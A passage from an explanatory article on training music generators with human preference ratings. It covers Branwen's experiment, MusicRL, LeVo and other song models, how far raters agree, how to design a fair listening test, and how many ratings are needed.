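In the released code, the reward model is the same size as the generator, so Branwen's had about a sixth as many weights as the one used for fiction. A larger network might have detected longer patterns, such as whether the second half of a tune answers the first, but it could also have memorized his few thousand pairs more easily. The simulated-rater test worked with a network of Branwen's size, so small networks can learn at least some preferences.

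Branwen's experiment separates almost none of these causes, because they were all present throughout. He varied only the KL penalty, and the generator collapsed on both settings, which suggests that the looser one was not the whole problem. The collapses also show that the training was strong enough to change the generator, since PPO made it much worse.

### The remedies Branwen proposed

Branwen suspected that the method itself wasted ratings, and he suggested several ways to get more from them.

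One was to fit explicit Bradley–Terry scores to the rated tunes first, which works only if each tune appears in several comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum on the order of N log N random comparisons to estimate N scores. Ignoring the constant factor, which the theory leaves open, Branwen's 7,429 comparisons would be enough for about a thousand tunes, but they involved up to 14,858, most of them heard once. He would have had to play a smaller set of tunes repeatedly, giving the reward model less variety to learn from.

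Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative of labeling each output as a winner or a loser, training an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, and using its raw score as the reward. Bai and colleagues took a different approach that came close to Branwen's idea. They trained a reward model on ratings of individual clips, so each clip already had a score.

His second proposal was to run gradient ascent on the tune itself by backpropagating through the reward model. DITTO has since done something similar with recordings, but little beyond small experiments has been done with notes or words. With Branwen's reward model, the method might only have been a faster way to find tunes that scored higher than they deserved.

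He also suggested pseudo-comparisons, in which a real tune automatically beats a generated one. These would require no listening, and more than 200,000 real tunes were available. Later projects have built similar pairs, matching Shakespeare's lines with a machine's and real ABC tunes with damaged copies. But a reward model can get every such comparison right by learning to recognize machine-made tunes. It would then push the generator to resemble the whole collection, including the dull tunes, which maximum likelihood training already does.

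The last proposal was to have many more people rate the tunes. At Branwen's pace, one listener would need 300 hours to make 60,000 comparisons, and 1,500 hours to make the 300,000 that Google's MusicRL project later gathered. A crowd can make that many, but the reward model then has to learn from many people's tastes instead of one person's.

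## What have large sets of ratings achieved in music?

Google DeepMind ran the first large test of preference training in music, with about forty times as many human comparisons as Branwen had. In *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron, Girgin and colleagues trained a generator on 300,000 comparisons by members of the public, and listeners clearly preferred the trained version to the original. Developers of newer song generators also use preferences, but they often have programs make most of the choices.

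### A public demo as a source of ratings

The generator was MusicLM, which turns a written description into 30 seconds of music. Google put a version of it on a public website, where visitors typed a description, got two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the better one. Cideron and colleagues didn't define "better" for visitors, because they wanted to record people's overall taste. They kept only the choices of visitors who had played both clips.

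They preferred visitors over paid raters because paid raters often live in different countries from a system's users, which can affect their taste in music. Paid raters also work for money rather than out of interest, so they need instructions, which can bias their choices. The website also improved on Branwen's set-up because both clips answered the same description, which made a slow waltz less likely to be compared with a fast polka.

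Cideron and colleagues started their reward model from a copy of MusicLM and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 285,000 of the pairs, in about one pass. It correctly predicted 60% of the choices in the other 15,000. When they started from random weights instead, the reward model did no better than chance. Evidently, a network could learn something about people's preferences from this many pairs only if it had already been trained on music.

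Guessing would match the visitors' choices 50% of the time, and in a small check the developers' own choices matched them no more than 60% of the time. Agreement may be low because two clips from the same generator and description can be about equally good. A weak judge can still guide training, because policy gradient methods average its scores over a great many clips, so random errors mostly cancel out while a small consistent tendency adds up.

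### Three trained versions

Cideron and colleagues trained MusicLM with REINFORCE and a KL penalty. This stage needed descriptions but no recordings. They used the 300,000 prompts from the website, a smaller set of captions, and about 4 million sentences based on a language model's descriptions of popular songs.

They trained the first version on two automatic rewards, the MuLan score for matching the description and a network's estimate of sound quality. The sound-quality reward also depends on human judgement, because the network learned from people's ratings, with three raters per clip. They trained the second version on the reward model for visitors' preferences, and made the third by training the first for another 1,000 steps on those preferences.

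Using all three rewards at once worked less well. Cideron and colleagues suggest this was because the rewards need different amounts of training. The preference reward led to over-optimization in fewer than 2,000 steps, while the other two rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimize. In over-optimization, the learned score keeps rising without people liking the music more.

The listening test used 101 descriptions covering many genres. Three raters compared each pair of clips, which gave 303 judgements for every pair of systems. The raters, who had more than six years' experience of listening to varied music, scored each clip from 1 to 5 based on how well it matched the description, its sound quality and its overall appeal.

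| Version | Win rate over the original | Average mark (original: 3.07) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rewards | 83% | 3.54 |
| Visitors' preferences | 74% | 3.54 |
| Automatic rewards, then visitors' preferences | 87% | 3.82 |

The win rates leave out ties. The first version, for example, won 65% of its comparisons with the original, tied 22% and lost 13%.

The best evidence that the visitors' choices were useful comes from comparing the first and third versions, which differ only in the last 1,000 steps. The third version won 66% of the time, so the visitors' choices improved the music even after training on text match and sound quality. The automatic rewards were still useful, since the third version also won 62% of the time against the version trained on preferences alone.

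The gain was smaller than the reward model predicted. Training on visitors' preferences raised the generator's average score from the reward model from −1.5 to more than 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 means that listeners should choose the trained generator 95% of the time. The 74% in the test corresponds to a gap of about 1. Part of the shortfall may be because Cideron and colleagues stopped training early, after listening to the results, so the version they tested may have scored below the peak. The raters were also not the people whose choices had trained the reward model.

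Another mismatch may have held the system back. The website ran a different version of MusicLM from the one Cideron and colleagues trained, so the reward model learned from clips unlike the ones it later scored. Other researchers can't test how much this mattered because, as Herremans and Roy point out, Google has not released the preference data.

### What the visitors cared about

Cideron and colleagues used the 15,000 held-out pairs to examine why visitors chose the clips they did. The clip with the higher MuLan score, which measures how well the music matches the request, won 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the higher sound-quality score won 53.3% of the time. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, so both measures predicted the choices only slightly better than chance. If visitors had cared mainly about getting what they asked for, the clip with the higher MuLan score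 should have won much more often.

Cideron and colleagues also trained reward models with part of the information missing. Removing the description made no significant difference to accuracy, but cutting the clips to three to five seconds lowered accuracy from 60% to 56%. Sound quality usually stays similar throughout a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. They concluded that visitors were also responding to musical qualities that take longer to hear.

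This is what one would expect of a tune, but the evidence is indirect, because a longer clip also gives the reward model more chances to detect an occasional fault in the sound. The two clips in a pair also came from the same generator, so they may have matched the description about equally well. If so, visitors couldn't have chosen between them by how well they matched, however much they cared about that. This is consistent with the listening test, in which the version trained on text match and sound quality easily beat the original, even though those two measures hardly predicted visitors' choices.

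### Song generators since 2025

A generator that sets given lyrics to music may sing the wrong words or ignore the requested style, and a song that gets both right can still be dull. Developers therefore often train on separate preferences for how accurately a song follows the lyrics, how well it matches the prompt, and how musical it is.

*LeVo* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describe two such generators from Tencent. *HeartMuLa* (2026) and *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) present two other open models. Alibaba's WanSong uses both DPO and ReFL.

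| System | How the developers decided which song was better | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| LeVo | Musicality: a reward model trained on people's rankings. Lyrics and prompt: automatic measures | DPO on each goal, then a merger of the three models |
| LeVo 2 | Musicality: a network that predicts experts' ratings. Lyrics and prompt: automatic measures | Fine-tuning, DPO on fixed pairs, DPO on new pairs |
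| WanSong | People's choices, and a reward model for each of three goals | DPO, then ReFL |
| HeartMuLa | Automatic measures for all goals | DPO on each goal, then a merger of the three models |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | Signals from inside the generator | DiffusionNFT and GRPO |

### From a few thousand rankings to 60,000 pairs

The LeVo project used a reward model to extend a limited set of human rankings. Lei and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 lyrics and their generator produce several songs for each. They crowdsourced rankings of the songs for 4,000 of these lyrics, kept the comparisons on which people largely agreed, and trained the reward model on them. The model then scored all the songs. The researchers used only pairs with a large gap in scores, setting the minimum so that more than 80% of the selected pairs were correct. This gave them about 60,000 pairs for musicality.

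The 80% doesn't mean that LeVo's reward model was better than MusicRL's, because the agreement rule and the minimum gap removed close contests, while the test in *MusicRL* included them. Discarding close contests makes sense for DPO, which gives a narrow win the same weight as a clear one, but the generator then gets little training on the difference between a good song and a slightly better one.

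The pairs for the other two goals came from automatic measurements rather than listeners' choices. For lyrics, a speech recognizer transcribed the singing and a program counted wrong, missing and added speech sounds. For the prompt, a network similar to MuLan measured how well each song matched the requested style.

Ten music professionals then marked songs from LeVo with and without preference training, from 1 to 5.

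| Quality | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.18 | 3.42 |
| Vocal melody | 3.71 | 3.93 |
| Accuracy of lyrics | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Harmony of voice and instruments | 3.76 | 3.90 |
| Clarity of structure | 3.97 | 4.09 |
| Sound quality | 3.93 | 3.96 |

The commercial system Suno v4.5 got 3.59 overall in the same test, so DPO closed more than half of the gap. The professionals probably weren't just rewarding a cleaner recording, because sound quality hardly changed. However, they heard only the model trained for all three goals, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from people's rankings and how much from the automatic pairs.

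Alibaba relied on people's choices for all three goals. Chen and colleagues do not report how many choices they collected, and they did not compare WanSong with and without preference training.

WanSong and Suno v5 tied for musicality at 6.17 on SongBench, an outside measure, but WanSong scored 5.49 to Suno v5's 4.18 on Chen and colleagues' own measure, a network trained on 80,000 songs with human annotations. Chen and colleagues developed this measure because they thought the outside ones had too little training data to generalize well, and they may be right. But their measure would favour WanSong if the same annotators or guidelines also shaped WanSong's reward models, and they do not say whether this was the case.

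### Lyrics against musicality

Training a generator for one goal can worsen its results on another. In the LeVo experiments, DPO on the lyric pairs alone cut the rate of wrong speech sounds from 10.6% to 6.5%, while DPO on the musicality pairs alone raised it to 11.2%. Lei and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each of three goals and took a weighted average of the models' weights, which gave an error rate of 7.2%. Merging probably works because all three models start from the same generator and their weights stay close to the original ones. It also lets a developer change the balance between the goals later without more training.

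The *LeVo 2* experiments test the conflict more directly because people rated many of the alternatives. Twenty music professionals scored songs from 1 to 10. All the versions in the table started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Preference training | Overall musicality | Errors in sung lyrics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 10.6% |
| Lyrics only | 4.77 | 9.0% |
| Prompt match only | 4.71 | 10.6% |
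| Musicality only | 5.23 | 11.4% |
| One model trained on all goals together | 4.91 | 10.1% |
| Three models merged | 5.17 | 9.9% |
| Mainly lyrics and prompt, then musicality on fixed pairs | 5.21 | 9.4% |
| Mainly lyrics and prompt, then musicality on new pairs | 5.37 | 9.2% |

Training only for lyrics or only for prompt match made the songs less musical than no preference training, a drop that the error rate alone would not have shown. Training on all the goals together also lowered musicality. Lei and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates, in which a change that helps one goal undoes progress on another.

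They solved this by training for the goals in order. In the first round of DPO, they mostly paired better songs with ones that had wrong words or matched the prompt poorly, and the better song had to be at least as musical. In the second round, they chose pairs for musicality, and the winner also had to match the prompt better and have no serious lyric errors. The model kept the first round's gains in lyric accuracy after the second.

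The second round also used new songs. The program generated ten songs for each new lyric and paired the two that differed most in musicality. After every 100 training steps, it updated the generator that produced these songs. This method did better than a second round on fixed pairs, scoring 5.37 against 5.21, much as Hung and colleagues found with sound effects. The method required songs for 160,000 lyrics, far too many for people to rate.

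The judge was a network trained on 11,717 songs from leading generators. Experts agreed with it 73% of the time when its scores for two songs differed by 0.2, and 90% of the time when they differed by 0.5. Given the 73% figure, the Bradley–Terry model would predict about 92% for the larger gap, so the network's scores roughly fit the model, at least on the songs that the experts compared.

### How much does the preference stage add?

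Preference training was only one source of LeVo 2's improvement. Overall musicality was 4.61 after pretraining. Fine-tuning on the top 0.5% of songs in each category, as scored by the same network, raised it to 5.02. The first round of DPO raised it to 5.12 and the second to 5.37. A last stage, which trained a separate part of the model to add detail to the voice and accompaniment, raised it to 5.48. The two rounds of DPO added 0.35, slightly less than the 0.41 from fine-tuning on the top-scoring songs.

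Quality labels made an even larger difference. During pretraining, the developers labelled each song with one of five musicality levels, from the top 5% to the bottom quarter. Removing these labels from pretraining and the last stage lowered the final score from 5.48 to 4.92. The labels also allow a sampling technique that exaggerates the difference the top label makes to the generator's predictions. Turning off only this technique lowered the score to 5.33, so it probably accounts for only part of the labels' effect. The generator apparently learned quality from the labels, which Branwen had doubted was possible. However, removing the labels slightly improved control over genre and instruments.

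These results suggest that a network that rates songs well is useful at every stage of training. The developers used one network to label the pretraining data, select songs for fine-tuning and choose the pairs for DPO. A developer who has paid for a few thousand expert ratings can therefore get more from them than by using them for preference training alone.

HeartMuLa's developers also evaluated each stage, but only with automatic measures. They generated four songs per prompt and made three sets of pairs, based on lyric errors, similarity to the requested style, and scores from two networks that predict human ratings, AudioBox and SongEval. The table shows the effect of each stage, with the SongEval average on a scale of 1 to 5.

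| Stage | Lyric errors, English | Lyric errors, Chinese | SongEval, English | SongEval, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18.3% | 11.7% | 4.03 | 4.10 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.1% | 10.7% | 4.41 | 4.46 |
| DPO | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.43 | 4.40 |

HeartMuLa's DPO stage clearly improved the lyrics, but SongEval scores barely changed, and they fell in Chinese. The developers had used SongEval to choose some of the pairs, so if anything the scores should have exaggerated the gain. The scores may have changed little because the developers had already used SongEval to select songs for fine-tuning, which may have left less to improve. Nine listeners later compared HeartMuLa with other systems but not with its own earlier stages, so whether people would hear any musical benefit from DPO is unknown.

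### Rewards without listeners

Gong and colleagues wanted to avoid the biases of human preferences and outside reward models, so they built ACE-Step 1.5's rewards from the system's own calculations. In this system, a language model plans the song and a diffusion model turns the plan into sound.

For the diffusion model, the reward depends on attention, the part of the network's calculation that determines which lyrics influence each moment of sound. If the singing follows the lyrics, attention should move steadily through the words from first to last, so the reward measures whether attention covers every word, moves forward and stays concentrated. Gong and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between this score and human judgements of how well the singing and lyrics align.

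For the planner, they use the fact that the same model can also describe music. It first plans a song from a description, then calculates how probable the description is given the plan. The reward is the pointwise mutual information:

log p(description | plan) − log p(description)

If the plan raises the probability of "upbeat pop song" from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the reward is log 2, or 0.7. If another plan raises "bossa nova with flute and brushed drums" from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the reward is log 100, or 4.6, even though that description is still much less probable than the first. Subtracting the second term therefore stops the planner from getting high rewards for music that fits only a vague description.

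Both rewards measure whether a song follows instructions, not whether it is good. The system also used outside judgement earlier, when Gemini, Google's language model, described 5 million of the training recordings and reward models trained on 4 million artificial errors helped filter the data. Gong and colleagues' main table of results covers a version without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what the internal rewards contributed.

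Developers can also use ratings that others have collected. In *VIBE*, Bhosale, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of background music for videos. They measured tempo and key directly, but for musicality they used CMI-RM, a reward model published alongside a large collection of human preferences. Such models let a small team train on listeners' judgements without running its own website to collect them, though those judgements may not match its own audience's.

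### What companies disclose

Commercial services are in a good position to learn from listeners. According to Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an interview with Suno's chief executive, 90% of the people who use Suno on a given day make something. If a user keeps one version of a song and discards another, the company could record the choice as a preference.

Suno has disclosed little about whether or how it trains its models on users' preferences. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the company trained its v6 models on licensed Warner music and user data, and incorporated "preference learnings" from earlier models. That suggests some use of preferences, but it doesn't reveal the number of ratings, the training method or the size of any gain. Suno's help page *What's New in v5.5* describes a feature called My Taste that draws on information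 such as the genres a person uses most. Adapting to one person this way differs from using everyone's choices to improve a shared model.

Lei and colleagues state that none of the companies behind the recent commercial song generators they cite, including Suno and Udio, has disclosed its training method. Google has disclosed much more about MusicRL, but that was a research project and doesn't show how the company trains its later products.

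This secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from the commercial systems' success. In the *LeVo 2* listening test, Suno v5 scored 5.72 for overall musicality, compared with 5.48 for LeVo 2. Suno may have had more ratings, better recordings or a larger model, and a comparison of finished songs can't separate these possible causes.

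## How far do raters agree, and what can a listening test show?

Two people who hear the same pair of generated clips often disagree about which is better. MusicRL's developers judged 156 pairs that visitors to Google's website had already judged. Cideron and colleagues report that the two sets of choices matched 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They compare this with agreement of 73–77% on text summaries. With only 156 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about eight points either way.

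Two newer studies found more agreement. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected 4,027 choices from 31 annotators (the CMI-Pref dataset) and gave some pairs to more than one person. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller check. Two of them judged 30 pairs from Music Arena, a public website for comparing generators, without knowing how visitors had voted.

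| Whose choices | Pairs judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL's developers and website visitors | 156 | 60% |
| First TuneJury researcher and Music Arena visitors | 30 | 63% |
| Second TuneJury researcher and Music Arena visitors | 30 | 70% |
| The two TuneJury researchers | 30 | 87% |
| CMI-Pref annotators, on pairs that several of them judged | 492 | 72% |
| CMI-Pref test set, original and repeat judgements | 500 | 75% |

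The two TuneJury researchers agreed with each other more than with the public. People who work together may listen for the same things, or the public may vote less carefully, but 30 pairs are too few to tell.

Some agreement figures look high until they are compared with chance. Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, had three crowdworkers judge each of 126 pairs from their MusicPrefs collection. The workers could answer A, B or tie, so if they had chosen at random, at least two would have given the same answer 78% of the time. In the study, at least two gave the same answer on musicality for 88% of the pairs, and on sound quality for 76%.

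Other large collections provide no direct figure for agreement between raters. In *Music Arena*, Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025) describe a platform where visitors type their own prompts and vote on newly generated tracks, so a pair normally gets one vote. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) collected 15,600 choices, known as AIME, but also only one per question.

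In *SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four musically trained raters marked each of 2,399 songs from 1 to 5. The paper doesn't report how far they agreed, but we can estimate a rough minimum from another result. A network trained on the marks predicted the average musicality marks of new songs with a correlation of 0.92. Random differences between raters limit how well anything can predict an average of four marks, so for the correlation to be that high, the marks of any two raters must correlate at about 0.57 or more. The raters probably found it easier to agree than those in MusicRL, because the songs came from five generators and some were off-pitch or incomplete.

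A reward model can learn from raters who often disagree. Suppose each listener has a 72% chance of choosing the clip that most people prefer. Two listeners then agree 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), but a reward model that always picked that clip would match 72% of choices. This may be why Ma and colleagues' reward model, CMI-RM, matched 78% of the choices in their test set, slightly more than the 75% agreement between people.

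### Carelessness, close contests and taste

Some disagreement comes from careless rating, but carelessness alone is unlikely to explain why agreement in MusicRL was only 60%. Suppose attentive people would have agreed on 75% of the pairs, and the developers were all attentive. For agreement to fall to 60%, visitors would have had to choose at random 60% of the time. That rate seems too high for people who volunteered a choice after playing both clips.

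Close comparisons probably matter more, since both clips in a MusicRL pair came from the same generator. Ma and colleagues asked annotators to rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. A version of CMI-RM matched 81% of the choices with confidence above 3, but only 67% of those below 3.

Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. A developer could separate taste from the other causes by asking the same listener about the same pair on another day. A listener who is careless or finds the clips almost equal will often change their answer, while one with unusual taste will usually repeat it.

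Averaging several people's ratings reduces the effect of careless answers and makes small differences easier to detect. If each person independently picks the better tune 70% of the time, a majority of nine picks it 90% of the time. But averaging also hides differences in taste between raters.

Suppose half of all listeners love sparse piano pieces and half love dense electronic ones. On the Bradley–Terry scale, each group gives its favourite a score of 2 and the other group's favourite −2, while everyone gives an inoffensive pop tune 0.5. The piano and electronic pieces tie at 50%, even though every listener strongly prefers one of them. The pop tune is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of them 55% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would therefore score it highest, and the generator would learn to make more tunes like it.

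A personal reward model could avoid this by adding an adjustment for each listener to the shared score. To estimate the adjustment, a developer needs many choices from the same person. Each AIME participant answered only three questions about which clip they preferred, which is far too few. Music Arena is more suitable because it replaces each visitor's IP address with an anonymous code, so researchers can link one person's votes over time. Branwen's reward model was already personal, but thousands of his own ratings brought no improvement.

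### Whose taste the ratings record

| Collection | Who rated | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen's folk tunes | One listener | About 10 seconds of each tune |
| MusicRL | Visitors to a Google demo | Two 20-second clips |
| Music Arena | Visitors, probably with many Americans and AI enthusiasts | At least 4 seconds of each track |
| AIME | Paid participants aged 18–34 who spoke fluent English and used streaming services | Two 10-second clips |
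| MusicPrefs | Paid crowdworkers | Two clips, without the prompt |
| SongEval | 16 raters with musical training | Whole songs |
| CMI-Pref | 31 annotators | Two clips, half of them 30 seconds or shorter |

The people who judge a trained generator are often not the people whose ratings trained it. The generator may therefore have improved for the original raters even if the judges hear no improvement. When the judges do hear one, the result is more convincing because the improvement appeals to both groups, as in MusicRL, where experienced listeners preferred a generator trained on the choices of ordinary visitors.

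Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, tested how well one group's ratings predict another group's choices. They took AudioBox, a set of networks trained on ratings from 158 people who had passed a qualifying test, and used it to predict which MusicPrefs clips the crowdworkers would find more musical. The best of its four scores predicted their choice correctly 62.3% of the time.

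Zhang and colleagues interpret this as very poor agreement, but the figure also reflects the network's own errors. Ma and colleagues found that the same score predicted 68% of Music Arena votes and 71% of CMI-Pref choices. The crowdworkers may therefore have been less careful than those raters, or the pairs they compared may have been closer in quality.

Musical training seems to change some judgements, but not most of the obvious ones. In *TuneJury*, Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on choices from Music Arena, AIME and MusicPrefs. It predicted 82% of comparisons based on the SongEval raters' marks, and adding some of those marks to its training raised this to 91%. But the test compared only songs with clearly different marks, on which people are most likely to agree. Trained and untrained listeners may disagree more on harder comparisons, as they did over SymphonyGen's orchestral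 pieces.

A reward model can also learn a group's preferences among genres. CMI-RM gives higher musicality scores to classical, jazz and pop than to electronic and experimental music. The generators may be better at the higher-scoring genres, but if the scores reflect the annotators' taste, training on those scores would push a generator away from electronic and experimental music. Ma and colleagues also found that the model's ratings of how well music follows instructions are more accurate for instructions in English than for those in less widely used languages.

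Modrzejewski and colleagues mention design studies with music therapists that identified requirements that ratings of clips don't capture. One of these studies was on a songwriting tool for Deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

### What short clips leave out

A listener who hears only a short clip can judge the sound, the groove and perhaps one phrase of melody, but not whether a chorus returns or an ending works. At 120 beats per minute in four-four time, a 10-second clip contains five bars and a 20-second clip contains ten, while a sixteen-bar verse takes 32 seconds.

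The choice of excerpt matters too. For AIME, Grötschla and colleagues cut longer tracks to the ten seconds with the most energy, so that participants wouldn't hear a stretch of silence. This probably removed most quiet introductions and endings. Participants preferred three commercial systems to real recordings from an open music collection, but that result might not hold for whole songs.

People don't always listen to the whole of a long clip. Half the clips in CMI-Pref lasted at least 30 seconds, but the median listening time was 13.5 seconds. Ma and colleagues gave a reward model, CMI-RM, different amounts of each track to see how well it could predict people's preferences. On Music Arena tracks lasting one to two minutes, it predicted 64% of votes from the first ten seconds and 81% from the whole track. On CMI-Pref tracks of the same length, the figures were 88% and 90%. CMI-Pref's annotators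 may have decided mostly from the openings, while Music Arena's visitors may have responded to something later.

If listeners choose before they have heard enough of a song to judge its structure, a reward model can't learn about structure from their choices. Yao and colleagues avoided this by asking raters to listen to each song in full and rate the clarity of its structure separately.

### What a fair comparison needs

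To find out whether training improved a generator, a developer should have listeners compare it with the version from before training, without telling them which is which. Small clues can still reveal which generator made a track. Music Arena waits until both tracks are ready before playing either, so that listeners can't identify a generator by its speed, and it doesn't display the tracks' lengths.

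Listening tests should randomize the order of the clips. Ma and colleagues had an audio-language model, Qwen3-Omni, judge about 130,000 pairs in both orders. For musicality, it chose the same set of clips 52% of the time when they came first and 59% when they came second. People may not share this bias toward the second clip, but an effect of that size could hide a real improvement or be mistaken for one.

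Both generators also need the same prompts, and listeners should either always see the prompt or never see it. CMI-RM predicted musicality choices better with the prompt (76%) than without it (70%), even though musicality was meant to be judged separately from instruction following. Ma and colleagues suggest that someone who has read "lo-fi" in the prompt may hear rough sound as a deliberate choice.

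The result of a listening test also depends on what raters are asked. In MusicPrefs, people gave the same answer for musicality and sound quality on only 61% of pairs, so a generator could win on one and lose on the other.

The developer should choose the prompts before hearing any results and use the first output for each, or a random one. If someone picks the best examples by hand, the test measures the picker's skill as well as the generator's quality. If users will normally hear the best of ten outputs, the test can compare the best of ten from each generator, selected by the same method.

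The best judges are people who took no part in the training. The reward model used in training must not be the judge, because selecting clips by a score can raise the score without improving the music. For example, if a developer gives every clip a random number and keeps the highest-numbered clip from each group of ten, the average number rises but the music doesn't improve. A second automatic judge is safer, but it may share the first one's mistakes, especially if both learned from the same ratings.

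Public voters bring a broader range of tastes, but selected judges are easier to check for carelessness. Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a leaderboard that uses selected judges. These approved evaluators hear two tracks from the same prompt without knowing which system made them, and votes from the general public don't affect the rankings.

### How many comparisons are enough to detect an improvement

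Suppose listeners would prefer the trained generator 55% of the time if a developer could run an endless test. A real test has to distinguish this from an even split. By the usual standard, it should wrongly announce a difference only 5% of the time when there is none (the 5% level) and detect a real one 80% of the time (80% power). For a true win rate p, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

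n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

At p = 0.55, this gives about 780. With that sample size, the observed win rate must exceed 53.5% to be significant, which will happen in four out of five tests if the generator's true rate is 55%.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Detecting an advantage half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. Ties don't count toward these totals, so if a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 980 comparisons. Branwen's blind test, with 210 comparisons, had about an 83% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% but only a 30% chance of detecting one of 55%.

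The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. In each MusicRL comparison, three raters judged each pair of clips, for a total of 303 judgements. If the generators are closely matched and any two raters agree 75% of the time, 303 such judgements provide only about as much information as 150 on separate pairs. A developer who can collect 780 judgements should therefore use 780 different pairs rather than have three people judge each of 260. Spreading the work over many listeners also helps, because a few people's tastes can decide the result however many clips they hear.

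Small tests can miss useful improvements. Ma and colleagues used CMI-RM to select the best of three or the best of ten clips from two small generators. Listeners compared any two options at most 50 times. For one generator, MusicGen, they significantly preferred the best of ten to the best of three (p = 0.016). They did not significantly prefer the best of three to an unselected clip for either generator (p = 0.10 and 0.24). But a test with 50 comparisons would miss a true win rate of 60% more often than detect it, so choosing the best of three may still have helped.

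## How many ratings are enough?

At Branwen's pace of 200 comparisons an hour, one person would need 25 hours to make the 5,000 ratings that Ziegler and colleagues used to train a generator in a style of fiction. The 60,000 they used for summaries would take 300 hours, and MusicRL's 300,000 would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

The number of ratings is a poor measure of the effort they took, because clips differ in length and a single rating can involve one, two or four clips.

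| Project | What people did | Approximate listening time |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2,301 marks for clips averaging 34 seconds | 22 hours |
| Branwen | About 7,400 choices between two ten-second clips | 37 hours |
| Feng and colleagues | About 2,000 rankings of four songs | 400 hours, if songs averaged three minutes |
| MusicRL | 300,000 choices between two 20-second clips | 3,300 hours |

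StepFun's experts produced the fewest ratings in the table, but they may have spent ten times as long listening as Branwen did.

### What a more accurate judge is worth

Ratings improve a generator through a judge, usually a reward model, and a weak judge helps very little. Suppose 10% of a generator's tunes are excellent, and a program generates two and keeps the one the judge picks. Both are excellent 1% of the time, and exactly one is excellent 18% of the time. If the judge picks the excellent tune with probability a when there is exactly one, the listener gets an excellent tune with probability 0.01 + 0.18a.

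| How often the judge is right | Excellent tunes kept |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10.0% |
| 60% | 11.8% |
| 70% | 13.6% |
| 80% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 19.0% |

Generating more tunes doesn't make up for the 60% judge's errors. If its scores are true quality plus bell-shaped random noise, its top pick out of ten will be excellent only about 16% of the time, compared with 65% for a flawless judge.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic. Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on pairs that include close ones, and it should do better when one tune is excellent and the other isn't. A weak judge can also be more useful for policy gradients, as it was in MusicRL, because its random mistakes average out. But if it consistently scores loud clips higher, the generator will learn to make loud clips.

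### More pairs or better features

Kim and colleagues trained their reward model, TuneJury, on 17,554 human-rated pairs from four collections, then retrained it without each collection in turn. The table shows how often each version predicted people's choices. The first test used new pairs from the same four collections, and the other two used pairs that were not in any version's training data.

| Training pairs | Collection left out | Same four collections | CMI-Pref | Music Arena |
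|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,554 | None | 70.9% | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| 16,983 | Music Arena | 70.6% | 73.8% | 69.1% |
| 15,542 | MusicPrefs | 70.3% | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| 15,063 | SongEval | 70.6% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 5,074 | AIME | 66.8% | 72.0% | 71.3% |

Increasing the number of pairs from 5,074 to 17,554 raised accuracy on the first test by four points. By the formula above, that gain would raise the share of excellent tunes from 13.0% to 13.8%. Rating the extra pairs would take 62 hours at Branwen's pace.

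Even those four points may not come from the number of pairs. AIME supplied 77% of the pairs in the first test, so the version trained without AIME had to judge mostly unfamiliar material. On CMI-Pref and Music Arena, that version did about as well as the full one, even though it was trained on less than a third of the ratings. It did worse on PAM, a collection of clips that people had marked for musicality, where its correlation with the marks was 0.48, compared with 0.61 for the full version. Isolating the effect of quantity would require training on random samples of different sizes from the same mixture.

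The source of the ratings may matter more than their number. Music Arena supplied only 571 of the training pairs, but leaving them out lowered accuracy on other Music Arena votes by 2.8 points, while leaving out AIME's 12,480 pairs lowered it by 0.6. A few hundred ratings from the intended audience may therefore help as much as thousands from elsewhere. The evidence is weak because Kim and colleagues trained each version only once, and differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

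Kim and colleagues also tried changing TuneJury's features while keeping the ratings the same. Large pretrained networks produce these features, called embeddings, from each clip and its prompt. The ratings train only a small network on top, which has 2.8 million weights and takes minutes to train. Using the 16,983 pairs without Music Arena, the researchers replaced the embeddings with those of another pretrained network, MuQ-MuLan. Accuracy on CMI-Pref rose from 73.8% to 76.8%, and on Music Arena from 69.1% to 70.0%. Correlation with experts' marks in another collection, MusicEval, rose from 0.71 to 0.78, though on PAM it fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

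So better features improved three of these four results without any new ratings. This fits with MusicRL, where a reward model trained from random weights learned nothing useful from 285,000 pairs. A network that already represents rhythm, harmony and timbre needs ratings only to learn which combinations people like.

### Labels from another model

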